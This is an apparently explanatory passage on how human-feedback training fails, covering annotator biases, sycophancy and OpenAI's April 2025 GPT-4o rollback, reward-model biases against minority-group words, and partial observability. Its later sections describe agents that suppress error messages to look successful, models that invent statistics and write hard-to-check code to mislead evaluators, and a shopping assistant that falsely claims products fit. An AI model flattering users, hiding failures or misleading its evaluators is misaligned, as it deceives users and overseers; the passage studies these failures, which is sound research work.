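Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change only how people express their reward functions, not the reward functions themselves. Similarly, when a survey explains what counts as household income, the respondent's income stays the same but the answer becomes easier to interpret. If an annotator doesn't know whether to judge a move by its result or by the decision behind it, telling them helps for the same reason.

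However, a better fit is not evidence that the answers better reflect what people want. Developers could train people always to choose the left-hand clip, and a response model that predicted this would fit perfectly, though the answers would contain no information about what anyone wanted. In a milder case from the study, people trained in partial return gave answers that fitted the model much better, but the learned reward got worse. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguities of partial return, yet they conclude that all the training led to better rewards.

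The experiment also can't show whether training changes people's own values, because the researchers gave participants a reward function to apply. With real annotators, researchers could check this by training separate groups in different response models and learning a reward from each group's answers, using the model that group was taught. If the rewards agreed, the training probably changed only how people expressed themselves. If they disagreed, at least one group's training affected the result in a way the learner couldn't correct.

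"Which path has better immediate outcomes?" asks something different from which path someone prefers, so it isn't just a clearer wording. The answers can still be useful if the learner knows which question people answered. The paper suggests collecting both kinds of answer, because the learner can infer from answers about immediate outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from answers about preference that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

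Annotators can also depart from the response model on purpose. The paper cites studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Such answers resemble instructions more than reports of a preference, and neither partial return nor regret describes them.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

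The regret model assumes that people imagine the system behaving perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people judge an action partly by what they believe the system can do. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it might swerve.

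An annotator may pick the inland road because they distrust the car. If the learner assumes that the annotator had a perfect driver in mind, it will infer that the annotator dislikes cliff roads themselves, and a later, more capable car trained on that reward would still take the longer inland road. If the annotator trusts the car too much, the error is more dangerous, because the car learns to take roads it can't drive safely.

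The researchers tested this first with simulated annotators on a grid with two cliffs. The system moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the researchers varied the share that the annotators assumed. When the system made no random moves, annotators that correctly assumed none produced an average score of 7.92, compared with 1.71 to 3.49 for those that assumed some. When half the moves were random, the correct assumption led to a score of −7.36, and assuming no random moves led to −8.45. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10% random moves, where assuming none gave a better result.

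They then showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each.

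People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about the system can affect answers, but not that they usually affect them much.

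Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the system's limitations, or showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. This gives annotators accurate information that they can use as they normally would, whereas training them to calculate regret requires them to adopt a particular way of judging.

### How far a small error can spread

No response model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for systems that learn from people's demonstrations of a task.

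The paper's first theorem gives a discouraging result for tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. However small an error we allow in the response model, a person could differ from the model by less than that and still lead the learner to a reward with more than half the largest possible squared error. The proof constructs someone who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, except for a bias towards the particular actions the learner happened to observe. The paper acknowledges that real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

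The second theorem excludes such people. It requires that the probability of an action respond smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the response model, so the guarantee improves steadily as the model does. The paper gives a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, even though it seems natural.

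In the good case, a small error in the model of the annotators causes only a small error in the reward. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but 52% of people choose A because it sounds more confident. The Bradley-Terry fit gives a reward difference of $\ln(0.52/0.48)$, or about 0.08, when the true difference is 0.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played it, and they tended to crash before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank gradually as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only a single number, the position of the pad. The theory also assumes that a perfect response model would identify the reward uniquely.

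Large errors in the response model can matter more than people's biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared learners that knew the bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between the biases. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. A learner that knows this concludes nothing about the distant reward, but one that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that it can't be much better than the near one.

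Even the favourable theorem limits only the error in the reward, not the harm done by a system that maximises it. Hong and colleagues explain that they can't bound the harm without knowing where the system will be used, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. In the example of the two answers, a bonus of 0.08 for sounding confident hardly matters when the system chooses between A and B, but it could matter a great deal if the system can write thousands of other answers, some far more confident than any the annotators saw.

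## How style, confidence and flattery sway human ratings

Premise 5 is that people's answers depend on what matters about the options, not on surface features such as length, confidence or flattery. This premise can fail even when preferences are stable and the response model is nearly correct. Annotators then tend to err in the same direction, and more data makes the error worse.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot they think the capital of Australia is Sydney, and annotators choose between an answer that corrects this to Canberra and a longer, friendlier one that agrees with the user. If the annotators are merely careless and 60% of them choose the correct answer, a majority of 11 annotators will be right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 will be right 98% of the time. If they are careful but like agreeable answers, and 60% choose the wrong one, the majority will be wrong 75% of the time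 with 11 annotators and 98% of the time with 101.

### How optimisation magnifies a shared bias

A 60 to 40 vote gives a fitted reward difference of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse what training does with such differences in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

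The policy that best trades reward against the drift penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to the original model's probability times $e^{r/\tau}$. Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $\tau$ is the penalty's weight, so a smaller $\tau$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose the original model says "Sydney" 20% of the time. The table shows how often it does so after training.

| Penalty weight $\tau$ | If 60% of annotators chose "Canberra" | If 60% chose "Sydney" |
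|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 94% |

Strong optimisation nearly eliminates the error that careless annotators introduce. But if annotators are biased and a modest majority of them favour the wrong answer, strong optimisation produces a model that almost always gives that answer.

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears if the original model is confident in the correct answer, because there are hardly any wrong answers to make more probable. This is reassuring for light optimisation but less so for strong optimisation. At $\tau = 0.1$, a model that originally answered "Sydney" 0.1% of the time would end up giving that answer about 5% of the time.

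The average reward can also be misleading. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0, while 90% of the answers that agree score −1 and the other 10% are so charming that they score 3. Agreeing answers then score −0.6 on average, so the reward model seems to favour corrections. Under light optimisation ($\tau = 5$), training does reduce agreement, from 20% to 19%. But under stronger optimisation ($\tau = 1$), agreement rises to 37%, because the few charming answers become much more likely. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that training was solving the problem.

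### Length, assertiveness and agreement

Researchers had documented several of these biases by 2023. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive AI answers sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*). Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

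More recent work measures how much such features help predict people's choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on a public set of Anthropic's preference pairs. They scored the models by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Ten models that saw only the text stayed below 0.74. When models also received each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, the best result rose to 0.84.

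This shows that the four features together help predict annotators' choices, but not that annotators are biased towards length. A longer answer may be better because it explains more. Annotators are biased towards length only to the extent that they prefer the longer of two answers when the extra words add nothing useful.

Agreement with a false belief is easier to classify because the right answer is known. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistake, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

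The corrections therefore scored higher on most questions, and some of the errors may have occurred because the reward model lacked the information to identify the right answer. But the errors had the predicted effect when the researchers sampled several answers from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers increased agreement with the user on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

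*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because comparisons can't separate better answers from merely more agreeable ones. This is right about collecting more of the same data, but it seems too strong for all preference data. Annotators who know that Australia's capital is Canberra, and who have no stake in the conversation, might prefer an answer that corrects a user who names another city to one that agrees.

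Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, which they haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Chatbot users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company explained the withdrawal in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. The updated model's replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

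OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

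Adding a useful signal can make the combined reward favour flattery by taking weight from another signal. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the honest answer wins by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If the primary signal's share falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

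Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, gave generally good results, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and launched the update because of the user trial. It later called this the wrong decision.

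The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the case does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up data. The failure of the trial is more informative. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test shared a weakness with the new training signal. A different kind of human judgement revealed the problem, through testers' impressions of the model as a whole and, after the launch, two days of monitoring that included user feedback. People may well like each of ten flattering answers and still dislike an assistant that always flatters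 them. In its first post, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence on how flattery affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and statements describing harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature.

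The article's headline figure, that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is a difference in percentage points. For general advice, the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that humans approved in 39.1% of cases and the models in 87.4% on average, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore approved 2.2 times as often as humans, or 124% more often.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases and the human consensus in none, so a relative increase cannot be calculated. Stanford University (2026) describes the 49 as an average over these two sets, and 48 and 51 average about 49 or 50. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* mixes up the two readings, giving "49 percent" in its text but correctly giving the models' lead in percentage points in one of its captions.

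The general-advice figures cover only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which excludes 57 to 86% of each model's answers and 68.5% of the human ones. The researchers also chose Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer, so the human rate there is zero by design. They asked the models only for a verdict on these posts, and a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The 51% average therefore shows that the models often disagreed with the community, but it isn't enough alone to tell whether the cause was flattery or bad judgement. The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025, so the results don't describe the newest models.

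The experiments with people are more relevant to reward modelling. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the community had blamed, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares participants who received support with those who received criticism.

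| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a supposed human or AI adviser | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

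Yet people rated the supportive answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to use the supportive model again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

However, the study compared flattering replies only with critical ones. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the criticism. Someone who prefers "you were right" to "your behaviour was unacceptable" might like a fair account of both sides best of all. The conflicts in the live chats were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who saw no need to apologise may have been correct.

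### When liking an answer is a bias

One could object that people are entitled to prefer a warm assistant, and that a developer who trains the warmth away is only imposing a different taste. This is partly right, since a reader's pleasure is most of what makes a poem about a goldfish good. OpenAI also wrote in its first post that no single default personality can suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

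An annotator who marks an answer as more accurate because they like its friendly tone has answered the wrong question. They really do like the tone, and that preference could properly count in a rating of tone.

People can also like an answer because they believe something false about it. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, some participants called the supportive model objective, fair or honest. Participants mentioned objectivity in 7% of their written reflections on the supportive model and 8% of those on the critical model, although the researchers had told the supportive model to take their side. Someone who values advice because it seems impartial would presumably value it less on learning that the model would also have sided with the other person in the quarrel. In earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, cited in the paper on Hofstadter-Mobius loops, models endorsed both sides of a moral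 conflict, depending on whose perspective they received.

One way to distinguish the cases is to tell people how the answer was produced and ask them to rate it again. Someone who wanted to know whether to apologise will probably lower their rating, but someone who wanted comfort after a bad day may well keep theirs the same, in which case the warmth was part of what made the answer good.

The test has limits, because a lower rating doesn't undo the advice's influence. In the second experiment, people trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice changed their view of the conflict just as much. The other person in the conflict also has a stake in the advice but doesn't rate it.

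Developers can often remove flattery without losing warmth. In the first experiment, one critical reply opened with "Hey there", promised to be honest "as a friend would", and then told the reader that they had been in the wrong. How people judged their own behaviour depended on whether the reply took their side. Whether its tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference.

### Biases that no annotator expressed

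A reward model can also acquire preferences that none of its annotators had. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten publicly available reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

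Two models from the same developer gave noticeably different scores, with one ranking "love" highest and the other "freedom". The second model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists" and above only a fragment of computer code. Other models also gave low scores to words for minority groups.

Christian and colleagues suggest that these words occur disproportionately in answers that annotators rejected as harmful. Suppose a group's name appears in only one answer of each pair, and annotators reject that answer 80% of the time because it is hostile to the group. A reward model based only on the name would give it a reward of $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39. The model would then penalise any mention of the group, although the annotators were objecting to the hostility.

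This explanation is plausible, though the word rankings alone don't prove it. One-word answers are unlike the text that reward models usually score, so the rankings may exaggerate the biases in full answers. But the researchers found similar biases in longer sequences.

Some of the differences may come from the language model that a reward model is built on. Reward models built on the same language model ranked words slightly more alike than their positions on a standard benchmark would predict. In this analysis, sharing a language model had a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for benchmark position.

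### Corrections and their measured effects

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. In the Sydney example, this penalty is 0.41, which cancels the annotators' bias and leaves the model saying "Sydney" 20% of the time, as it did before training.

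They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy with a penalty of this kind when selecting the best of several answers. They leave it to future work to test whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. To use any such penalty, the developer must detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for questions about capital cities but much harder for quarrels between siblings.

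After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before launches and let testers' impressions block a release. Its two posts about these changes include no measurements of their effect.

The method of Oprea and Bâra measurably improved the prediction of annotators' choices, but if annotators overvalue length, a model that predicts their choices better will reproduce that error more faithfully. A developer could remove the bias by fitting the separate length term to the annotators' choices and then leaving it out when scoring new answers. But this would also remove the credit that long answers deserve when a question needs a full explanation, and a developer couldn't tell from the annotators' choices how much of their preference for length to keep.

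## Rating outcomes that the evaluator cannot fully see or check

In 2017, researchers used people's judgements of videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so people gave it positive feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this as an early case of feedback that went wrong because of evaluators' mistaken beliefs.

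Premise 6 is that the person saw what the system did and what resulted. The people judging the hand clearly preferred grasping, but they mistook hovering in front of the ball for grasping it.

A second camera can correct an evaluator's mistake when the first camera missed part of what happened, but it doesn't help an evaluator who can see everything and still can't judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the evaluator can read every line but may not be competent to tell whether the proof is correct. In both cases people rate what they believe happened, but they need more information in the first case and more skill or time in the second.

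### Real and apparent returns

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what a learner infers in each situation, starting with evaluators who see everything. These evaluators compare whole courses of behaviour, and their choices follow the noisy-rationality formula. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the return, or total reward, of every course of behaviour up to one shared constant, so the learner can find the best behaviour.

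Under partial observability, the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or caused. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what might have happened and judges the behaviour by its average return under that belief. A learner that treats the evaluator as seeing everything will recover the apparent return, which is how good each course of behaviour looks to the evaluator. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this error, as with other errors that evaluators share.

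### An agent that hides its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. Success adds 10 to that value and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only a log of messages.

The agent can add a short command that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure is worth 1 less to the user than a visible one, because the user dislikes not being told about the failure. A hidden failure also produces the same log as stopping after the driver. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $1 - 5 - 1 = -5$, so the evaluator values this log at the average, −2.

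| After installing the driver, the agent | Real average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The last apparent return is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$. Training on this evaluator's comparisons therefore produces an agent that hides its errors, although the user would be better off with one that shows them. With these rewards, hiding looks better to the evaluator unless they are more than five-sixths sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

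Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define the overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the real one, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher. Here the error rises from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

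### An agent that proves too much

More suspicious evaluators can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. Suppose also that the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Real average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
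| Stops | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In this example of overjustification, training now favours an installation that will probably fail, because the visible error message proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. A policy exhibits overjustification relative to another if it has both a lower real return and a lower average underestimation error (the amount by which the real return exceeds the apparent one). The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

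The paper's main theorem concerns cases in which each course of behaviour always produces the same observations. In these cases, a policy that has the highest apparent return but isn't truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't have the highest apparent return.

A policy's apparent return equals its real return plus its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The second policy has a higher apparent return but a lower real return than the first, so it must have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error together with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with a lower real return is called overjustification.

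Another of the paper's examples shows that there may be no right amount of trust for evaluators to have. An agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth −1, and each happens half the time. By default, a successful installation leaves no message, so the log looks as if the agent stopped after Python. The agent can also request a detailed log, which proves success but annoys the user and lowers the value by 1 when the installation succeeds.

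The default installation is best, with a real average return of 3, compared with 2.5 for the detailed log and 1 for stopping. Suppose the evaluator believes with probability $q$ that a silent log means success. Stopping always produces this log, so it looks worth $1 + 5q$. The default installation produces the same log half the time and a visible failure, worth 0, the other half, so it always looks half as good as stopping. Training therefore favours an agent that stops and gets credit for installing NumPy if $q$ is above 30%, and one that uses the detailed log if $q$ is below 30%.

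These results depend on the evaluator not knowing how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average. Someone who knew that the agent always hides errors, for example, would read a missing message as a failure. They call this case unrealistic, since training keeps changing the policy and people are rarely perfect reasoners. Their experiments use simulated evaluators, so the results confirm the calculations but don't show how often real training goes wrong in this way.

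### What known beliefs leave undecided

A learner could try to correct for partial observability by using the evaluator's beliefs to interpret the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that several return functions can still fit every answer, even if the learner has unlimited data and knows those beliefs perfectly.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, a learner can infer from the feedback only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. They could both be worth 10, which is the truth, or success could be worth 0 with errors shown and 20 with errors suppressed. A learner that chose the second possibility would hide errors again.

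A change to the rewards cannot be detected from the evaluator's comparisons if it cancels out in the evaluator's average for every possible observation. Unlike adding a constant to every return, such a change can alter which behaviour is best. The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity, because the evaluator's other comparisons determine all but one of the returns and the average for the silent log determines the last.

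The researchers tested this in four cases: the two CUDA cases above, and the NumPy example with $q$ at 90% and at 10%. A learner that ignored partial observability failed in all four. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. It failed in the first CUDA case, where it still hid errors. The researchers also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns.

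### Evaluators with the evidence but too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the other failure, in which people can see the material but can't judge it well. They trained small language models, with 7 billion parameters, and compared people's judgements of the models' answers with the correct verdicts, both before and after training.

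In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, the answer the model chose and its argument for that answer. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

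The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the students themselves.

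| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the additional approval went to wrong programs. With the first reading reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

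The evaluators tried as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and the students checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. After it made up some economic statistics, one evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

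When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is less certain than the reading results because it comes from only ten evaluators (p = 0.049) and used a reward that imitated human judgement but was not learned from it.

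The study doesn't settle whether the effect persists with today's much stronger models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, so evaluators would have fewer wrong answers to approve, but it might make the remaining ones more convincing. Evaluators in the study also had no AI assistance, such as critiques or automatically written tests. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance hadn't tested whether it helps people catch subtle, misleading errors.

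### Crediting what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a judgement of what the person believed they saw. If the learner knows that someone thought the robot hand was holding the ball, it can treat their approval as evidence that grasping, rather than hovering, is good.

They represent behaviour by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The evaluator's score is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present. Suppose the evaluator values valid code at 2 and a vulnerability at −5. If they don't notice a vulnerability in valid code, they give the code 2. A learner that assumes they noticed it will conclude that vulnerabilities are harmless, whereas a learner that knows they missed it will conclude only that validity is worth 2.

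Now the evaluator sees another valid piece of code, notices its vulnerability and gives it −3. The second learner can calculate that the vulnerability is worth $-3 - 2 = -5$. The first learner has two pieces of code with the same features but scores of 2 and −3. If it averages them, it gets −0.5 and estimates that a vulnerability is worth −2.5. A learner can still find the correct value despite the evaluator's mistake if it accounts for the mistake and the evaluator notices vulnerabilities in some other cases. If the evaluator never notices any, their scores are compatible with any value for a vulnerability, including a positive one.

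As with Nora and the doughnuts, developers can't tell from the scores alone whether an evaluator missed a vulnerability or saw it and didn't mind. But they can investigate what the evaluator noticed without first settling what the evaluator wants. They could plant known vulnerabilities in some samples and ask evaluators to point out any they find.

Doing this for every feature and every answer would be much harder. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the list of features. The same model, instructed to think like a typical evaluator, could then estimate which features the person noticed. An earlier, less capable version could also do this, ideally one with the same blind spots as people.

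They present this as speculative, and the paper contains no experiments. An instruction to think like an evaluator might change what a model writes without changing its internal representations, and an earlier version of it might miss different things than a person would. The proposal also needs a model that can recognise the features that matter. To supervise mathematical proofs, for example, its representations would have to show whether a proof is correct, which the evaluators couldn't tell.

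### Waiting for the consequences

Another approach is to ask for feedback after people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares foresight feedback, in which people rate advice by the results they expect, with hindsight feedback, in which they see the results first. Misleading advice can raise people's expectations and so improve its foresight rating. It is less likely to get a better rating from someone who bought a television expecting 8K resolution and found that it doesn't have it.

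Waiting for real consequences can be slow and exposes people to bad advice, so Liang and colleagues simulate those consequences. In their main experiments, a language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, receives a simulated outcome and then compares two shopping assistants. The researchers train the assistant on these comparisons and score its advice by the customer's true utility. This is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product is unsuitable, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

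In simulations, training on immediate feedback made customers more satisfied while their true utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and utility.

The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 participants, with half using each assistant. Participants rated the conversation immediately and again after any buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product.

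| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings hardly differed between the two assistants, even though customers of the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. This is strong evidence that hindsight improves ratings when the important fact is hidden at first and easy to check later. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary human feedback shapes a model, because a language model gave the feedback used to train both assistants.

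Hindsight also requires an accurate account of the consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator may contain errors as long as they don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, because the assistant then can't improve its rating by distorting the prediction. But the assistant can still benefit from errors that are already there. If the simulator overrates a brand of television, an assistant can earn better ratings by steering customers to that brand. The researchers could easily avoid such errors in the shopping experiments because they had a table of every product's features, but no such table exists for advice about a career or a marriage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture consequences that unfold over several stages.

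People don't see everything about an outcome even after they experience its real consequences. Someone who pays $800 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $400 has a true utility of 0.5, but may be satisfied because they never hear of the cheaper one. With hindsight, the user would discover the hidden CUDA failure as soon as they tried to run a program that needed CUDA. A security vulnerability would take much longer to discover, since the code can work well for years before anyone attacks it.

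## When the learner can influence what people say

Premise 7 is that the learner did not shape the person's answer. The agent that hid its CUDA errors violated this premise by controlling what the evaluator saw. A learner's behaviour can also affect whom it asks, whether it asks at all, and what the person wants by the time they reply. For example, someone who has owned a television for a year can judge it well, but if an assistant has been talking to them about televisions all year, it may have changed what they look for in one.

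### Feedback as a target

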